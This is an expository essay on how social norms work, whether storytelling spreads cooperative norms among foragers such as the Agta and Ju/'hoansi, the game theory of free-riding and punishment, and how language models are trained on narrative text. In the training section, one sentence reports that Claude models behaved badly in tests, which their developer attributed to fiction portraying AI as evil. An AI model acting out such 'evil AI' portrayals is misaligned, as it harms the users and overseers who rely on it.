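# Storytelling and the transmission of social norms in human societies, and what it implies for AI

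## What norms, stories and language model training are

Social norms are the informal rules by which members of a group expect one another to behave, such as waiting one's turn or returning a favour. Children learn them by watching other people, being scolded and perhaps listening to stories. *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on narrative, notes that storytelling appears to be universal among human societies. Researchers disagree about how much it helps keep people cooperating. Some think that stories spread norms and help people act on them together. Others attribute cooperation mainly to punishment and reputation, or think that stories mainly entertain listeners and serve the tellers' interests.

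A language model is a computer program that produces text. It gets its abilities from an enormous body of human writing, much of it narrative. Whether it learns rules of conduct from stories, and whether it does so in anything like the way people do, depends partly on what we mean by "norm", "story" and "training".

### Social norms

People use the word "norm" for laws, habits, moral principles and common behavior. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm more narrowly, as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation) and that most of those people think one should follow it (a normative expectation).

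To "prefer" something here means that a person would choose it, all things considered, and has little to do with liking it. Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) gives the example of a mother who dislikes hitting her child but does it because the other parents around her hit theirs and would look down on her if she didn't. Bicchieri uses the term "reference network" for the people whose conduct and opinions matter to a given decision. This network can be narrow. In Brazilian favelas, she writes, residents punish theft from one another but not theft from outsiders.

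When a norm is in force, people feel entitled to complain if someone breaks it and to impose a sanction, a penalty that can range from a dirty look to expulsion from the group. Suppose a man pays the woman at the front of a cinema queue to let him in ahead of her. Everyone behind now waits longer, and Bicchieri's students react to the story with outrage. If he instead pays to swap places with her, and she goes to the back, nobody loses. Many people still dislike the deal, but they usually feel they have no right to complain.

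People follow a social norm only as long as others do, so one way to tell it from a habit is to ask whether they would continue if everyone else stopped. People would still use umbrellas in the rain, because umbrellas keep them dry whatever their neighbours do. Private moral beliefs also differ from social norms in this way, since someone who thinks cheating is wrong in itself has a reason to stay honest among cheats. The same rule, such as fairness, can be a social norm for one person and a moral conviction for another. Bicchieri suggests using people's excuses to tell which it is. A person who defends an unfair decision by pointing out that others are unfair too was treating fairness as a social norm.

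Norms depend on what people believe about others, and those beliefs can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A norm can also affect behavior when hardly anyone visibly obeys it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share their catch with. They would not have needed to do this if the norm of sharing had lost its force.

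In a rival account, the sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb their society's values from infancy until conforming becomes a need of their own, after which other people's behaviour should have little effect on theirs. The evidence is mixed but does not favour this as a general theory. People's stated beliefs about right conduct often predict their actions poorly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that often only their beliefs about what others approve of affect behaviour. This matters for storytelling because a story might change what a listener personally thinks is right or what the listener expects of other people. On Bicchieri's definition, only a change in expectations alters the norm directly.

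### Stories

Walsh and colleagues identify a story by its contents: particular events in a time and place, agents with goals, and a chain of causes that leads to an outcome. They treat this as a matter of degree. "John was out of milk, so he went to the store" has an agent, an event and a cause, but is barely a story. It becomes one if John looks up from the milk shelf and sees he is in the middle of an armed robbery.

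People can state a norm as a rule, such as "hunters must share their meat", or convey it through a story. The story might be about a hunter who hides a haunch under his bed, where his nephew finds it. That winter the hunter falls ill and lies alone because no one will bring him food. The rule covers every hunter and every hunt but gives no reason, while the story covers one hunter and leaves listeners to work out how it applies to anyone else. The story also includes details that the rule leaves out: what tempted the man, how others found out, how they reacted and how he suffered for it.

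That extra detail makes stories harder to interpret. Listeners fill the gaps with what they already know, which varies with their backgrounds. One may take the tale of the haunch as a lesson in generosity, another as a warning to hide meat more carefully. People also judge stories and arguments by different standards. They judge an argument by whether it is consistent and supported by evidence. According to Walsh and colleagues, they judge a story by whether it is lifelike, or at least plausible within its own world.

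### Two games

Researchers often study cooperation with games in which the players' choices earn money or points. Two of them stand for two quite different obstacles.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. Take four players with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. A player who pays in *c* tokens, when the four together pay in *T*, ends with

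10 − *c* + (1.5 × *T*) / 4.

If all four pay in everything, the pot of 40 grows to 60 and each gets 15. If nobody pays in, each keeps 10. If three pay in everything and one pays in nothing, the pot of 30 grows to 45 and each player receives 11.25, so the free-rider ends up with 21.25, including the 10 tokens he kept. The table shows one player's result depending on how many of the other three pay in all their tokens, assuming the rest pay in none.

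| Others who pay in 10 | Result of paying in 10 | Result of keeping 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 13.75 |
| 2 | 11.25 | 17.50 |
| 3 | 15.00 | 21.25 |

In every row, a player ends up with 6.25 more tokens by keeping his own than by contributing them. Each token in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens for the group but returns only 0.375 to the person who gave it. A player who cares only about tokens will therefore keep them whatever he believes about the others, although all four would be better off if everyone contributed. This is the free-rider problem. Better information about the other players does not remove it, but a fine of more than 6.25 tokens for not contributing would.

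*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) describes a different game, taken from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, while a hare runs past that any one of them could catch alone. In Skyrms's version, two hunters who both go after the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does.

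The stag hunt is a coordination problem, because each hunter does best by making the same choice as the other. A hunter whose partner goes for the stag gains nothing by going for the hare instead. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, which means that neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. A sensible hunter goes for the stag only if he is confident enough that his partner will too, and with these payoffs an even chance is not enough. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where pulling an oar is worthwhile only if the other man pulls too.

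The two problems can turn into each other. Skyrms considers a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person relative of the public goods game. In a single round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. Now suppose that after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another with the same partner, and that each player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each over the whole game. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator can expect only 7, because the gain from cheating comes only once. Against a constant defector, always defecting still earns more than conditional cooperation, 5 compared with 4. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, in which cooperating is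 the best choice only for a player who expects the other to cooperate.

Bicchieri makes a similar claim about norms. She argues that people need norms when their interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. A norm turns this situation into a coordination problem for those who accept it, but if they stop expecting others to comply, they go back to pursuing their own interests.

### Common knowledge

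Philosophers call something common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student comes to class knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but may think she is the only one who has heard. Then one of them says out loud, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but his lateness is now common knowledge among them.

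Common knowledge matters most in coordination problems. Two hunters may both be willing to hunt a stag together, yet each may still choose to hunt a hare because he doubts that the other is counting on him. A public announcement can remove that doubt when telling each hunter privately might not.

Some writers treat common knowledge as part of what a norm is. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), said of the norm against telling a racist joke that "it exists only because everyone knows that it exists". He concludes that a norm is in danger when someone flouts it in public and goes unpunished. Bicchieri's definition requires only beliefs about what others do and approve of. Unlike knowledge, such beliefs can be false, as they were in the landlords' case.

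### How developers train a language model

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to each possible next word in a text. Training is the process of setting these parameters.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. A training program gives the model a passage from a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing, and the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Suppose the passage runs "The hunter hid the meat, and his neighbours stopped", and the next word is "visiting". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "visiting", which is about 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After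 an immense number of such steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text.

Most of the stories a model learns from enter at this stage, including novels, folk tales, news reports, film scripts and anecdotes from internet forums. Training treats them the same way as manuals and essays, and does not distinguish heroes from villains. Predicting a swindler's next lie well lowers the model's penalty as much as predicting an honest answer well. Developers have begun to worry about what models learn this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has attributed some of their bad behaviour in tests mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

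Some developers add a shorter stage, midtraining, which uses the same method on text they have selected or produced for the purpose. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), for instance, midtrained models on synthetic documents, which are texts that a model wrote as training material. The documents discussed a "Model Spec", in which a developer describes how its models ought to behave. Synthetic documents can also be fiction, so a developer can use midtraining to give a model stories chosen for their moral.

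Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with example conversations, from which the model learns to predict the replies of a helpful assistant, one of the many characters whose words it can produce. Stories play a smaller part here, mostly as replies to users who ask for one. The examples may instead put a developer's stated principles into practice. Anthropic sets out its principles in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. It is closer to a set of explained rules than to a story. Claude uses the document to write training material, including conversations to which the principles might apply (Anthropic, *Claude’s new constitution*).

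In reinforcement learning, also part of post-training, the model writes its own answers or carries out tasks instead of imitating example text. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the results, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A story can still supply the setting when a task places the model in an invented situation and the score depends on what it does there.

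A user can also give a model a story after training by putting it in the prompt, the text the model responds to. This does not change the model's parameters, so the story can affect the model's behavior only while it remains in the text the model is working from.

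## The view that stories spread and coordinate cooperative norms

Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, make the fullest case that stories help people cooperate. They worked with the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the Philippines. They propose that storytelling evolved partly because it spread the norms foragers needed to act together.

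Most research on the evolution of cooperation deals with free-riding, but Smith and colleagues start from coordination problems, where people hold back because they are unsure about the others. Daniel Smith, the lead author, explains the idea in ProSocial World's *Solving Friction with Fiction* (2017) using a rowing boat much like Hume's. A rower who knows how to row still has no reason to pull if the person at the other oar "doesn't even know that they need to row the boat". He also needs to know that she knows what to do, which Smith calls "meta-knowledge".

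A story told to the whole camp can provide both. Each listener hears how a good camp-mate behaves and what happens to a bad one, and can see his neighbours hearing the same thing, which helps make the rule common knowledge.

### How a public story could change behaviour

In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the stag gets 4 if his partner joins him and 0 if not, while hunting hare always gets him 3. To make the stag his better choice, a story would have to leave him more than 75% confident that his partner will join him.

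Suppose each of two hunters thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other will hunt stag. The stag is then worth 2.4 to each of them, so both hunt hare, although both would rather have shared a stag. An elder tells them about hunters who all kept to their posts and fed the camp. If the story raises each man's estimate to 0.8, the stag is worth 3.2 and both go after it. They do so because they expect more of each other, though stags are no easier to catch and the men are no more generous.

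Rousseau's hunters all had to stay at their posts, so when there are more than two of them, a story has to give each hunter more confidence in every other. Among five hunters who decide independently, with the same payoffs, one who thinks each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of staying should expect only a 41 per cent chance that all four will stay. He needs about 93 per cent confidence in each man for hunting the stag to be worthwhile.

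In a one-round public goods game, no such change in belief makes contributing more profitable than keeping the money. The table uses the earlier four-player example and assumes that each of the other three players contributes either everything or nothing.

| Belief that each other player will cooperate | Hunting stag | Hunting hare | Paying in 10 tokens | Keeping 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
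| 0.6 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 10.50 | 16.75 |
| 0.8 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 12.75 | 19.00 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 21.25 |

A player who comes to expect more cooperation from the others expects a larger pot, but he still ends up 6.25 ahead by keeping his tokens. A story might get him to contribute anyway by making him ashamed not to, or afraid that the others would punish him, but the coordination argument would not explain that effect. The argument fits people who deal with one another repeatedly, since repetition can turn a free-rider problem into a stag hunt. Agta camp-mates, who share food every day, are in roughly that position.

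### What foragers tell stories about

If storytelling serves to coordinate behaviour, many stories should be about how to behave. Smith and colleagues asked three Agta elders for stories they normally tell children and each other. Over three nights, the elders told them four stories, all about animals or heavenly bodies.

In one story, the male sun and the female moon fight over which of them will light the sky. She proves as strong as he is, so they agree that he will light it by day and she by night. Smith and colleagues take this as a lesson in equality between the sexes. Another story is about friendship and helping someone worse off. A wild pig and a seacow love to race each other. When the seacow injures his legs, the pig carries him to the sea, where the seacow can swim while the pig runs along the land.

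In another story, a monkey leads the other animals against a giant and tricks him into a cave where they have hidden bees' and ants' nests. The monkey's friends congratulate him, then remind him that the monkey-eating eagle could still take him. The story is about teamwork and about a group stopping its cleverest member from setting himself above the others, an arrangement anthropologists call a reverse dominance hierarchy.

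In the remaining story, a winged ant decides that the other ants are not her friends. She turns to the bird, the wasp, the mosquito and the butterfly, who all tell her that she is an ant. When she goes home, the ants welcome her with the words "you are our queen". Smith and colleagues list group cohesion and social equality among the norms that this story promotes, but calling her a queen fits poorly with equality. They acknowledge that people within a society may understand its stories differently from the researchers who classify them.

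They also gathered 89 stories from seven forager societies in Southeast Asia and Africa and coded them by subject. About 70 per cent had social content, such as cooperation, sex roles, punishment or dealings with outsiders. Natural phenomena came next, at 39 per cent. A story could be coded under more than one subject.

Some of these stories describe harsh punishment. In a tale from the Andaman Islands, which Smith retells for ProSocial World, a dove and a small bird called Koio hunt pigs together. Koio steals the whole catch and hides up a tree to cook it. The dove's family is left with nothing to eat, but burning resin drips on them from the tree and reveals the thief. The dove plants sharpened stakes around the tree, makes the tree sink into the ground and throws water on the sleeping Koio's ear. Koio jumps out in fright and dies on the stakes.

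The 70 per cent figure depends on which stories reached the researchers. Ethnographers record what interests them, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes an unbiased sample hard to obtain. They first selected stories about social norms to compare with the Agta tales, then coded every story they had collected. They argue that a few disputed classifications would make little difference, because social content was nearly twice as common as any other kind. That is a fair answer to doubts about the coding, but it does not address possible bias in which stories were collected.

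One tale can also teach several things. Michelle Scalise Sugiyama, who studies the origins of storytelling, gives an Andamanese example in The Atlantic's *The Desirability of Storytellers*. A monitor lizard goes hunting for pigs, gets stuck in a tree and marries the civet who helps him down. An outsider might take this for a story about cooperation between the sexes, but a hunter could also learn from it which animals share a habitat. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* has plainer examples of practical knowledge in stories, such as a Yokuts story in which Jack Rabbit tells people which white rocks to strike together to make fire. Smith and colleagues accept that stories also pass on this kind of knowledge.

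If public stories help a group settle on a norm, that norm need not be egalitarian and can even be oppressive. Smith and colleagues contrast the foragers' tales with Bantu tales from southern Africa, most of which support the leader's authority. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy told The Atlantic about Maya-speaking people in southern Mexico whose tales of a winged demon helped restrict women's freedom of movement.

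### Storytellers and sharing in Agta camps

Smith and colleagues compared 18 Agta camps to see whether storytelling is associated with cooperative behaviour. They asked 297 people to name the best storytellers in their camp, as many as they liked. A camp's score was the proportion of its members who named each person, averaged across everyone in the camp. If people in a camp of ten received two nominations each on average, the score would be 0.2. The camps' scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.21.

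The researchers measured cooperation with rice, which the Agta value highly. In private, each of 290 adults looked at photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per photograph. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice, about a meal. Players could keep each token or give it to someone pictured. The researchers did not tell anyone in camp who had given what, and they handed out the rice before they left. On average, players kept 62.6 per cent of their tokens.

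People gave more in camps with higher storytelling scores. Each additional percentage point on the score was associated with giving away 2.2 percentage points more rice, after adjustment for camp size, how closely related the members were, and which of two municipalities the camp was in. The difference between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring camps would be about 39 percentage points, which is more than the 37 per cent that the average player gave away. But this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 69 points. Although 290 people played, storytelling was scored by camp, and there were only 18 camps.

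Cooperation might also encourage storytelling. Andrea Migliano, who led the wider research project, suggested in The Atlantic that people in a cooperative camp may have more time for fun stories, but said this would not explain why so many of the stories are about cooperation. Yet people who often cooperate also have more experience of cooperation to draw on in their stories, so the subject matter does not settle the question.

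Something else, such as how long people have lived together, could produce both the sharing and the storytelling. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of the Agta, found more reciprocal sharing in camps whose membership changed less. People who expect to meet again have a reason to repay favours, and people in a settled camp also have time to learn who tells a good story. The 2017 study checked for this in 11 camps with data on how often people interacted, and the association with storytelling remained.

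Respected elders are another possible explanation. An elder who tells good stories may also settle quarrels and instruct the young directly, so a camp with several such elders might share more rice even if they never told a story. Garfield and Lew-Levy (2025) compared ethnographic accounts of egalitarian hunter-gatherers and discuss how leaders promote cooperative norms. They also argue that research on teaching has paid too little attention to customs whose purpose is hard to see.

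The storytelling score rises when people name more of their neighbours, so it partly measures how freely they praise others. In some camps everyone named at least one storyteller, while in one camp 62.5 per cent of people named nobody. Smith and colleagues interpret this variation as real differences in skill. It could equally reflect how well people in a camp think of one another, which might also make them more willing to feed their neighbours. The researchers suggest that future studies measure the amount of storytelling more directly.

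It is also unclear how the coordination argument would explain generosity with rice. Anyone who gave away a token lost a meal, whatever others did. As in the public goods game, trusting other people more would not have made giving benefit the giver. If stories did make the Agta more generous, it was probably by strengthening a social norm of sharing, in Bicchieri's sense. Strengthening such a norm is harder than getting two willing hunters to trust each other.

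Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational". They propose following camps over time as good storytellers join and leave, or telling people a cooperative story before they play a game. Other researchers have run experiments with stories, including radio dramas in Mexico and Rwanda.

### What storytellers get in return

An evolutionary explanation also has to explain why anyone becomes a skilled storyteller. Telling stories well requires practice, which takes time that could go to fishing. If a good story makes the whole camp work together better, people who only listen can free-ride, since they benefit without spending that time. Other things being equal, they should leave more descendants than the storytellers, and the skill should become rarer.

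Smith and colleagues propose that listeners reward storytellers. They asked 291 Agta to name up to five people they would most like to live with. They classed as skilled anyone who was named as a storyteller more often than the average for their camp. The odds of someone choosing a skilled storyteller were 1.95 times the odds of their choosing a less skilled person, after adjustment for kinship, age, sex, distance between houses and other reputations. The equivalent figure was 1.5 for a reputation as a good fisher and 2.02 for being a parent, child or sibling of the person choosing. Skilled storytellers also received more rice in the game.

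Storytellers also had an average of 0.53 more living children than other people in their camp of the same age and sex (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.96). People like having storytellers around and share food with them, which helps them raise more children. If those children inherit or learn the skill, storytelling can become more common even though everyone in camp enjoys its benefits.

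This account does not explain why listeners reward storytellers. A listener who gives rice to a storyteller helps to maintain a benefit that the whole camp shares, and he could leave that to his neighbours. So the free-rider problem comes up again, this time over who rewards the storyteller. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say what individuals gain by cooperating with storytellers. One answer they suggest is that people reward storytellers because they enjoy their stories or learn from them. That would remove the difficulty, but then storytellers would prosper whether or not their stories improved cooperation.

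Good storytellers may also be popular for more ordinary reasons. Lisa Zunshine, an English professor, suggested to The Atlantic that creative people may have other traits that make them attractive partners. Scalise Sugiyama pointed out that accomplished storytellers know a lot about food, weather and animals. And parents with many children get more practice at telling stories, so having a large family could make people better storytellers, rather than the reverse.

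The Agta may also have just named people they liked. Migliano replies that they would then have named the same people for every skill, but they picked different people for storytelling, hunting and medicine. The correlations between these reputations were generally weak. Reputations for fishing seem to have been accurate, since in one camp where the researchers had records for 16 fishers, the people with better reputations caught more per hour. The researchers had no such records for storytelling, only their own impression that many of the people named were engaging and knowledgeable company.

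Few studies have looked at storytelling skill in other foraging societies. Schniter (2018), who studied how the skill changes with age among the Tsimane of Bolivia, notes that research on subsistence societies has more often focused on food production.

### Talk by day and by night

The Agta study measured people's reputations for storytelling but not how much time they spent on it. *Embers of society* (Wiessner, 2014) gives evidence on this from the Ju/'hoansi (also known as the !Kung) of the Kalahari Desert. In 1974 the anthropologist Polly Wiessner took notes on 174 conversations at two of their camps in Botswana, each involving at least five people and lasting at least 20 to 30 minutes. Decades later she returned to have 68 of the stories she had heard by firelight retold and recorded.

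People talked about different things by day and at night. According to *Firelight talk of the Kalahari Bushmen* (2014), a University of Utah summary, 81 per cent of night-time conversations involved stories, compared with 6 per cent of daytime ones. Complaints, criticism and gossip made up 34 per cent of conversations by day and 7 per cent at night. Economic matters such as hunting made up 31 per cent by day and 4 per cent at night. Wiessner told the Los Angeles Times (2014) that daytime talk was often "kind of nasty".

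The stories were mostly about people the listeners knew or knew of, and covered fights over meat, murders, extramarital affairs and truck breakdowns. According to a summary of the study on Peaceful Societies, a website of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, the storytellers did not moralise or single out heroes for praise. Listeners had to work out any lesson for themselves. After an afternoon of arguing about a marriage in camp, people might tell stories that evening about past marriages.

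Wiessner thinks such stories give people an overall picture of how their institutions work, in a society with little formal teaching. One of these institutions is *xaro*, an exchange system in which partners pledge to house and feed each other in hard times. The networks a Ju/'hoan person has in mind may extend as far as 120 miles. A listener who has never met a distant partner can learn from stories what that person is like and how people treat their partners. Complaints around camp could hardly do as much to build trust across a region. This seems the most promising part of the case for stories, because it concerns people who seldom meet and cannot easily observe each other's behavior.

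Wiessner calls her study exploratory, and it shows what people talked about but not that the talk made them more cooperative. Her results also offer some support for the opposing view. More than 67 per cent of the daytime conversations about social matters such as food sharing and kinship included verbal sanctions. The Ju/'hoansi, whose use of criticism Wiessner had studied earlier (2005), openly enforced norms mostly during the day, when they told the fewest stories.

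Hobaiter and Dominy (2026) build a much larger theory on the difference between day and night. In *Firelight and the origins of spoken language*, they propose that language itself arose from storytelling around fires. They argue that other apes manage the practical tasks of daily life without language, so early humans may have needed it for something else. They offer this as a theory to be tested and predict, for example, that stories should differ from ordinary talk in rhythm and grammar. Even if they are right, it would not follow that early stories kept people cooperating. Wiessner cautions that "we can't tell about the past from the Bushmen."

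### Tales across societies and generations

If stories keep norms alive, societies with different stories should behave differently. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue looked for such differences in *Folklore* (2021), using a catalogue of oral traditions from about 1,000 societies compiled by the anthropologist Yuri Berezkin. They found that people tend to be more trusting and more prosperous today if they descend from societies in whose tales tricksters, characters who get their way by cheating, are more often punished.

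A society's laws or courts might explain both how much its people trust others and which stories they tell. Michalopoulos and Xue therefore also examined the children of immigrants, who grew up in the same country but whose ancestors told different stories, and found similar patterns. This makes present-day institutions in the ancestral homeland a less likely explanation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the stories, because parents who distrust strangers can teach their children that distrust without telling them trickster stories. People may also tell stories about punished cheats because they already disapprove of cheating. Still, the catalogue covers far more societies than the 89 forager stories do, and Michalopoulos and Xue did not have to choose the stories themselves.

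On this view, stories must also last if they are to pass norms from one generation to the next. Researchers study the history of stories with methods that biologists developed to reconstruct the ancestry of species. These methods suit folktales because, as *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood* explains, a tale gains and loses parts as people hand it down, leaving related versions that resemble one another. In *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*, da Silva and Tehrani (2016) asked whether societies share tales because they are neighbours or because they descend from the same population. For a number of tales, common descent strongly predicted which societies shared them, while distance did not. People had apparently inherited these stories along with their languages, and the oldest may go back about 6,000 years.

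A plot can survive for thousands of years without carrying a cooperative norm. One of the tales that da Silva and Tehrani trace to the Bronze Age is "The Smith and the Devil", in which a blacksmith bargains with an evil being for the power to weld anything to anything. He then uses that power to stick the being to something immovable and get out of his side of the deal.

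## The view that sanctions and reputation keep norms in force

Many researchers think norms last because people who break them face mockery, fines, beatings or the loss of friends willing to help. On this view, a tale about a thief who comes to a bad end may discourage stealing, but people are restrained mainly by the prospect of being punished themselves.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the four-player public goods game, a player who cares only about tokens will pay in his 10 only if he expects to lose more than 6.25 by keeping them. To put this generally, let *T* now stand for the tokens that one player withholds, *m* for the multiplier and *N* for the number of players. Each token he keeps is worth 1 to him, while each token he pays in returns only *m*/*N*, so he gains

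*T*(1 − *m*/*N*)

by withholding. The expected penalty must exceed this amount. With the numbers above, it is 10 × (1 − 1.5/4), or 6.25.

The penalty is an expected one because free-riders sometimes escape punishment. If a free-rider has an even chance of having to pay, the fine must exceed 12.5 tokens. If his chance is one in four, it must exceed 25, which is more than the 21.25 tokens he would have if everyone else contributed. Harsher fines therefore cannot always make up for poor detection. Free-riding is even harder to deter in large groups. With forty players and the same multiplier, a player gains 9.625 tokens by keeping 10, and his neighbours will find it harder to notice.

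### Who pays to punish

The punisher usually loses something as well. Suppose every token a player spends on punishment takes three from the free-rider. One player can spend 3 tokens to impose a fine of 9, which is enough. If the free-rider contributes in the next round as a result, each of the other three players receives an extra 3.75. The punisher comes out 0.75 ahead, while the two who did nothing gain the full 3.75. If the group breaks up after the first round, the punisher has lost 3 tokens and gained nothing. Everyone therefore wants the free-rider punished but would prefer that somebody else do it, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

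Sharing the cost of punishment makes it a coordination problem, much like the stag hunt. If all three contributors spend one token each, they take 9 from the free-rider, but if only two do, they take 6, which is too little to deter him. Each contributor therefore has reason to spend his token only if he expects the other two to spend theirs.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, analysed another solution in 1992, in which people also punish those who fail to punish. In their model, this kind of punishment can stabilise any behaviour, even one that helps nobody. Under a rule that everyone must burn 10 tokens each round, a person who expects to lose 12 tokens for disobeying will burn the 10. If he also expects to lose more by ignoring an offender than by punishing one, he will punish, so nobody gains by being the first to stop obeying or punishing.

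The threat of punishment could thus explain why a norm persists, but not why it is good. It would account equally well for sharing meat and for the pressure on the reluctant mother in Bicchieri's example to hit her child. According to *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies* (Fitouchi and Singh, 2023), Boyd has since argued that groups whose punishments happen to support cooperation do better than other groups, so their norms spread. Fitouchi and Singh favour a different account of what punishment is for.

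### Reputation as a cheaper penalty

People can also punish a cheat by refusing to help him, which requires no sacrifice and saves them the effort of helping. This idea is central to the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others later receive help from third parties who have heard about it.

Suppose that helping someone costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the receiver. People help everyone except those they know to be cheats, and they know a given partner's reputation with probability *q*. When two cooperators meet and help each other, each gains *b* − *c*. A cheat gives nothing, and receives *b* only from a partner who doesn't know about him, so he can expect (1 − *q*)*b*. Cooperating pays better than cheating if *b* − *c* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to

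*q* > *c*/*b*.

If a giver loses 1 unit by sharing a meal and a hungry neighbour gains 3, cooperating does better than cheating only when people know their partners' reputations more than a third of the time. When they know them only 20 per cent of the time, a cheat can expect to gain 2.4 units and a cooperator 2. At 50 per cent, the cheat's expected gain falls to 1.5. A camp of thirty people should easily exceed the one-third threshold, but a city of strangers would fall short unless news about people travelled well.

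The formula assumes that the news is true and that people interpret it correctly. Someone who refuses to help a cheat may look like a cheat to an onlooker. In theoretical models, reputation supports cooperation better when people excuse such refusals, as Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020) explain in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*. They also cite a model in which cooperation collapses once people can lie about others to benefit themselves.

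Their own experiment was a fairly hard test of gossip. Participants played a series of two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners, whom they could not choose. After five rounds, they could start sending one another happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and giving them reputation points. In some sessions each player had a limited number of points to give, and in some the points were worth money.

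Gossip clearly raised cooperation only in the sessions where points were both scarce and worth money. In those sessions, cooperation rose from 21.1 per cent in the first five rounds to 32.9 per cent in the sixth, then fell. In every version of the game, cooperation returned to its starting level or dropped below it.

The messages were mostly accurate, so lying does not seem to have been the main problem. Players sent only 52 per cent of the messages they could have sent, which left many partners without a known record. When points were scarce and worth money, players also sent more negative messages about people with high scores, who were their rivals. Players with good reputations kept their good standing when they defected against someone with a bad one, but they lost points on average.

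Outside the laboratory, people can usually avoid partners they distrust, so gossip has more effect there than it had in this experiment. Earlier experiments also found that reputation supported cooperation when players could see accurate records of what others had done. Gossip seems to work less well when little of it reaches the people who need it, or when gossipers are competing with the people they talk about.

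### Punishment in the laboratory

In the best-known experiments on punishment, published in 2000 and 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students play a public goods game in groups of four. In some rounds, players could see what each of the others had contributed and pay to reduce that person's earnings. Contributions fell over time when players lacked this option and rose when they had it, nearly reaching the maximum in groups that stayed together.

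In the 2002 experiment nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if a free-rider reformed. Most participants still punished at least once, usually people who had contributed less than average. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment. The result suggests that anger at free-riders may partly solve the second-order problem, because some people will pay to punish even when they gain nothing.

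In *Cross-Societal Variation in Norm Enforcement Systems*, a review of research on punishment in different societies, Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues note that punishment supports cooperation when it harms the target much more than the punisher, and when the target cannot retaliate. If the target can retaliate, revenge may leave everyone worse off. They also describe an experiment in 16 industrialised populations. People in all of them spent similar amounts on punishing low contributors, but in some populations they also punished those who had contributed most.

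Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether groups would maintain a custom of punishing as their members changed. Students played in groups of ten for ten rounds. In each round, a student could pay up to 50 cents into a pot that the experimenters doubled. A student who punished took 10 cents from everyone who had contributed less than a set amount. By the formula above, a player who kept all 50 cents gained 50 × (1 − 2/10), or 40 cents, so at least four students had to punish to cancel the gain. After the tenth round, the students wrote advice, which an experimenter read aloud to the next ten. In a second experiment, some students returned to play with newcomers instead of leaving advice.

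When punishing was free, about eight of the ten students punished in the last groups of the series. When it cost one cent, an average of 4.2 did, almost exactly the number needed. In all four series at that price, punishing declined over several groups and then recovered. At two cents, only one student in ten punished by the end, and at five cents, between two and three did.

So a group can pass on a habit of punishing together, but in this experiment that happened only when punishing cost very little. Punishment also does not fully explain the contributions, which stayed fairly high in the two-cent groups although few people punished. The students could also send one another written messages in every round, and Baum had found earlier that messages alone increased contributions substantially.

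### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

The Ju/'hoansi, whose firelight stories Wiessner recorded in the Kalahari, also complained about people during the day. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed her notes on 308 conversations from 1974 and 1996–97. Of these, 56 per cent contained criticism of someone and 7 per cent praise. People praised someone for generosity only once. Wiessner suggests that praise threatens equality, because thanking someone for meat implies that sharing it was more than routine and may create a debt.

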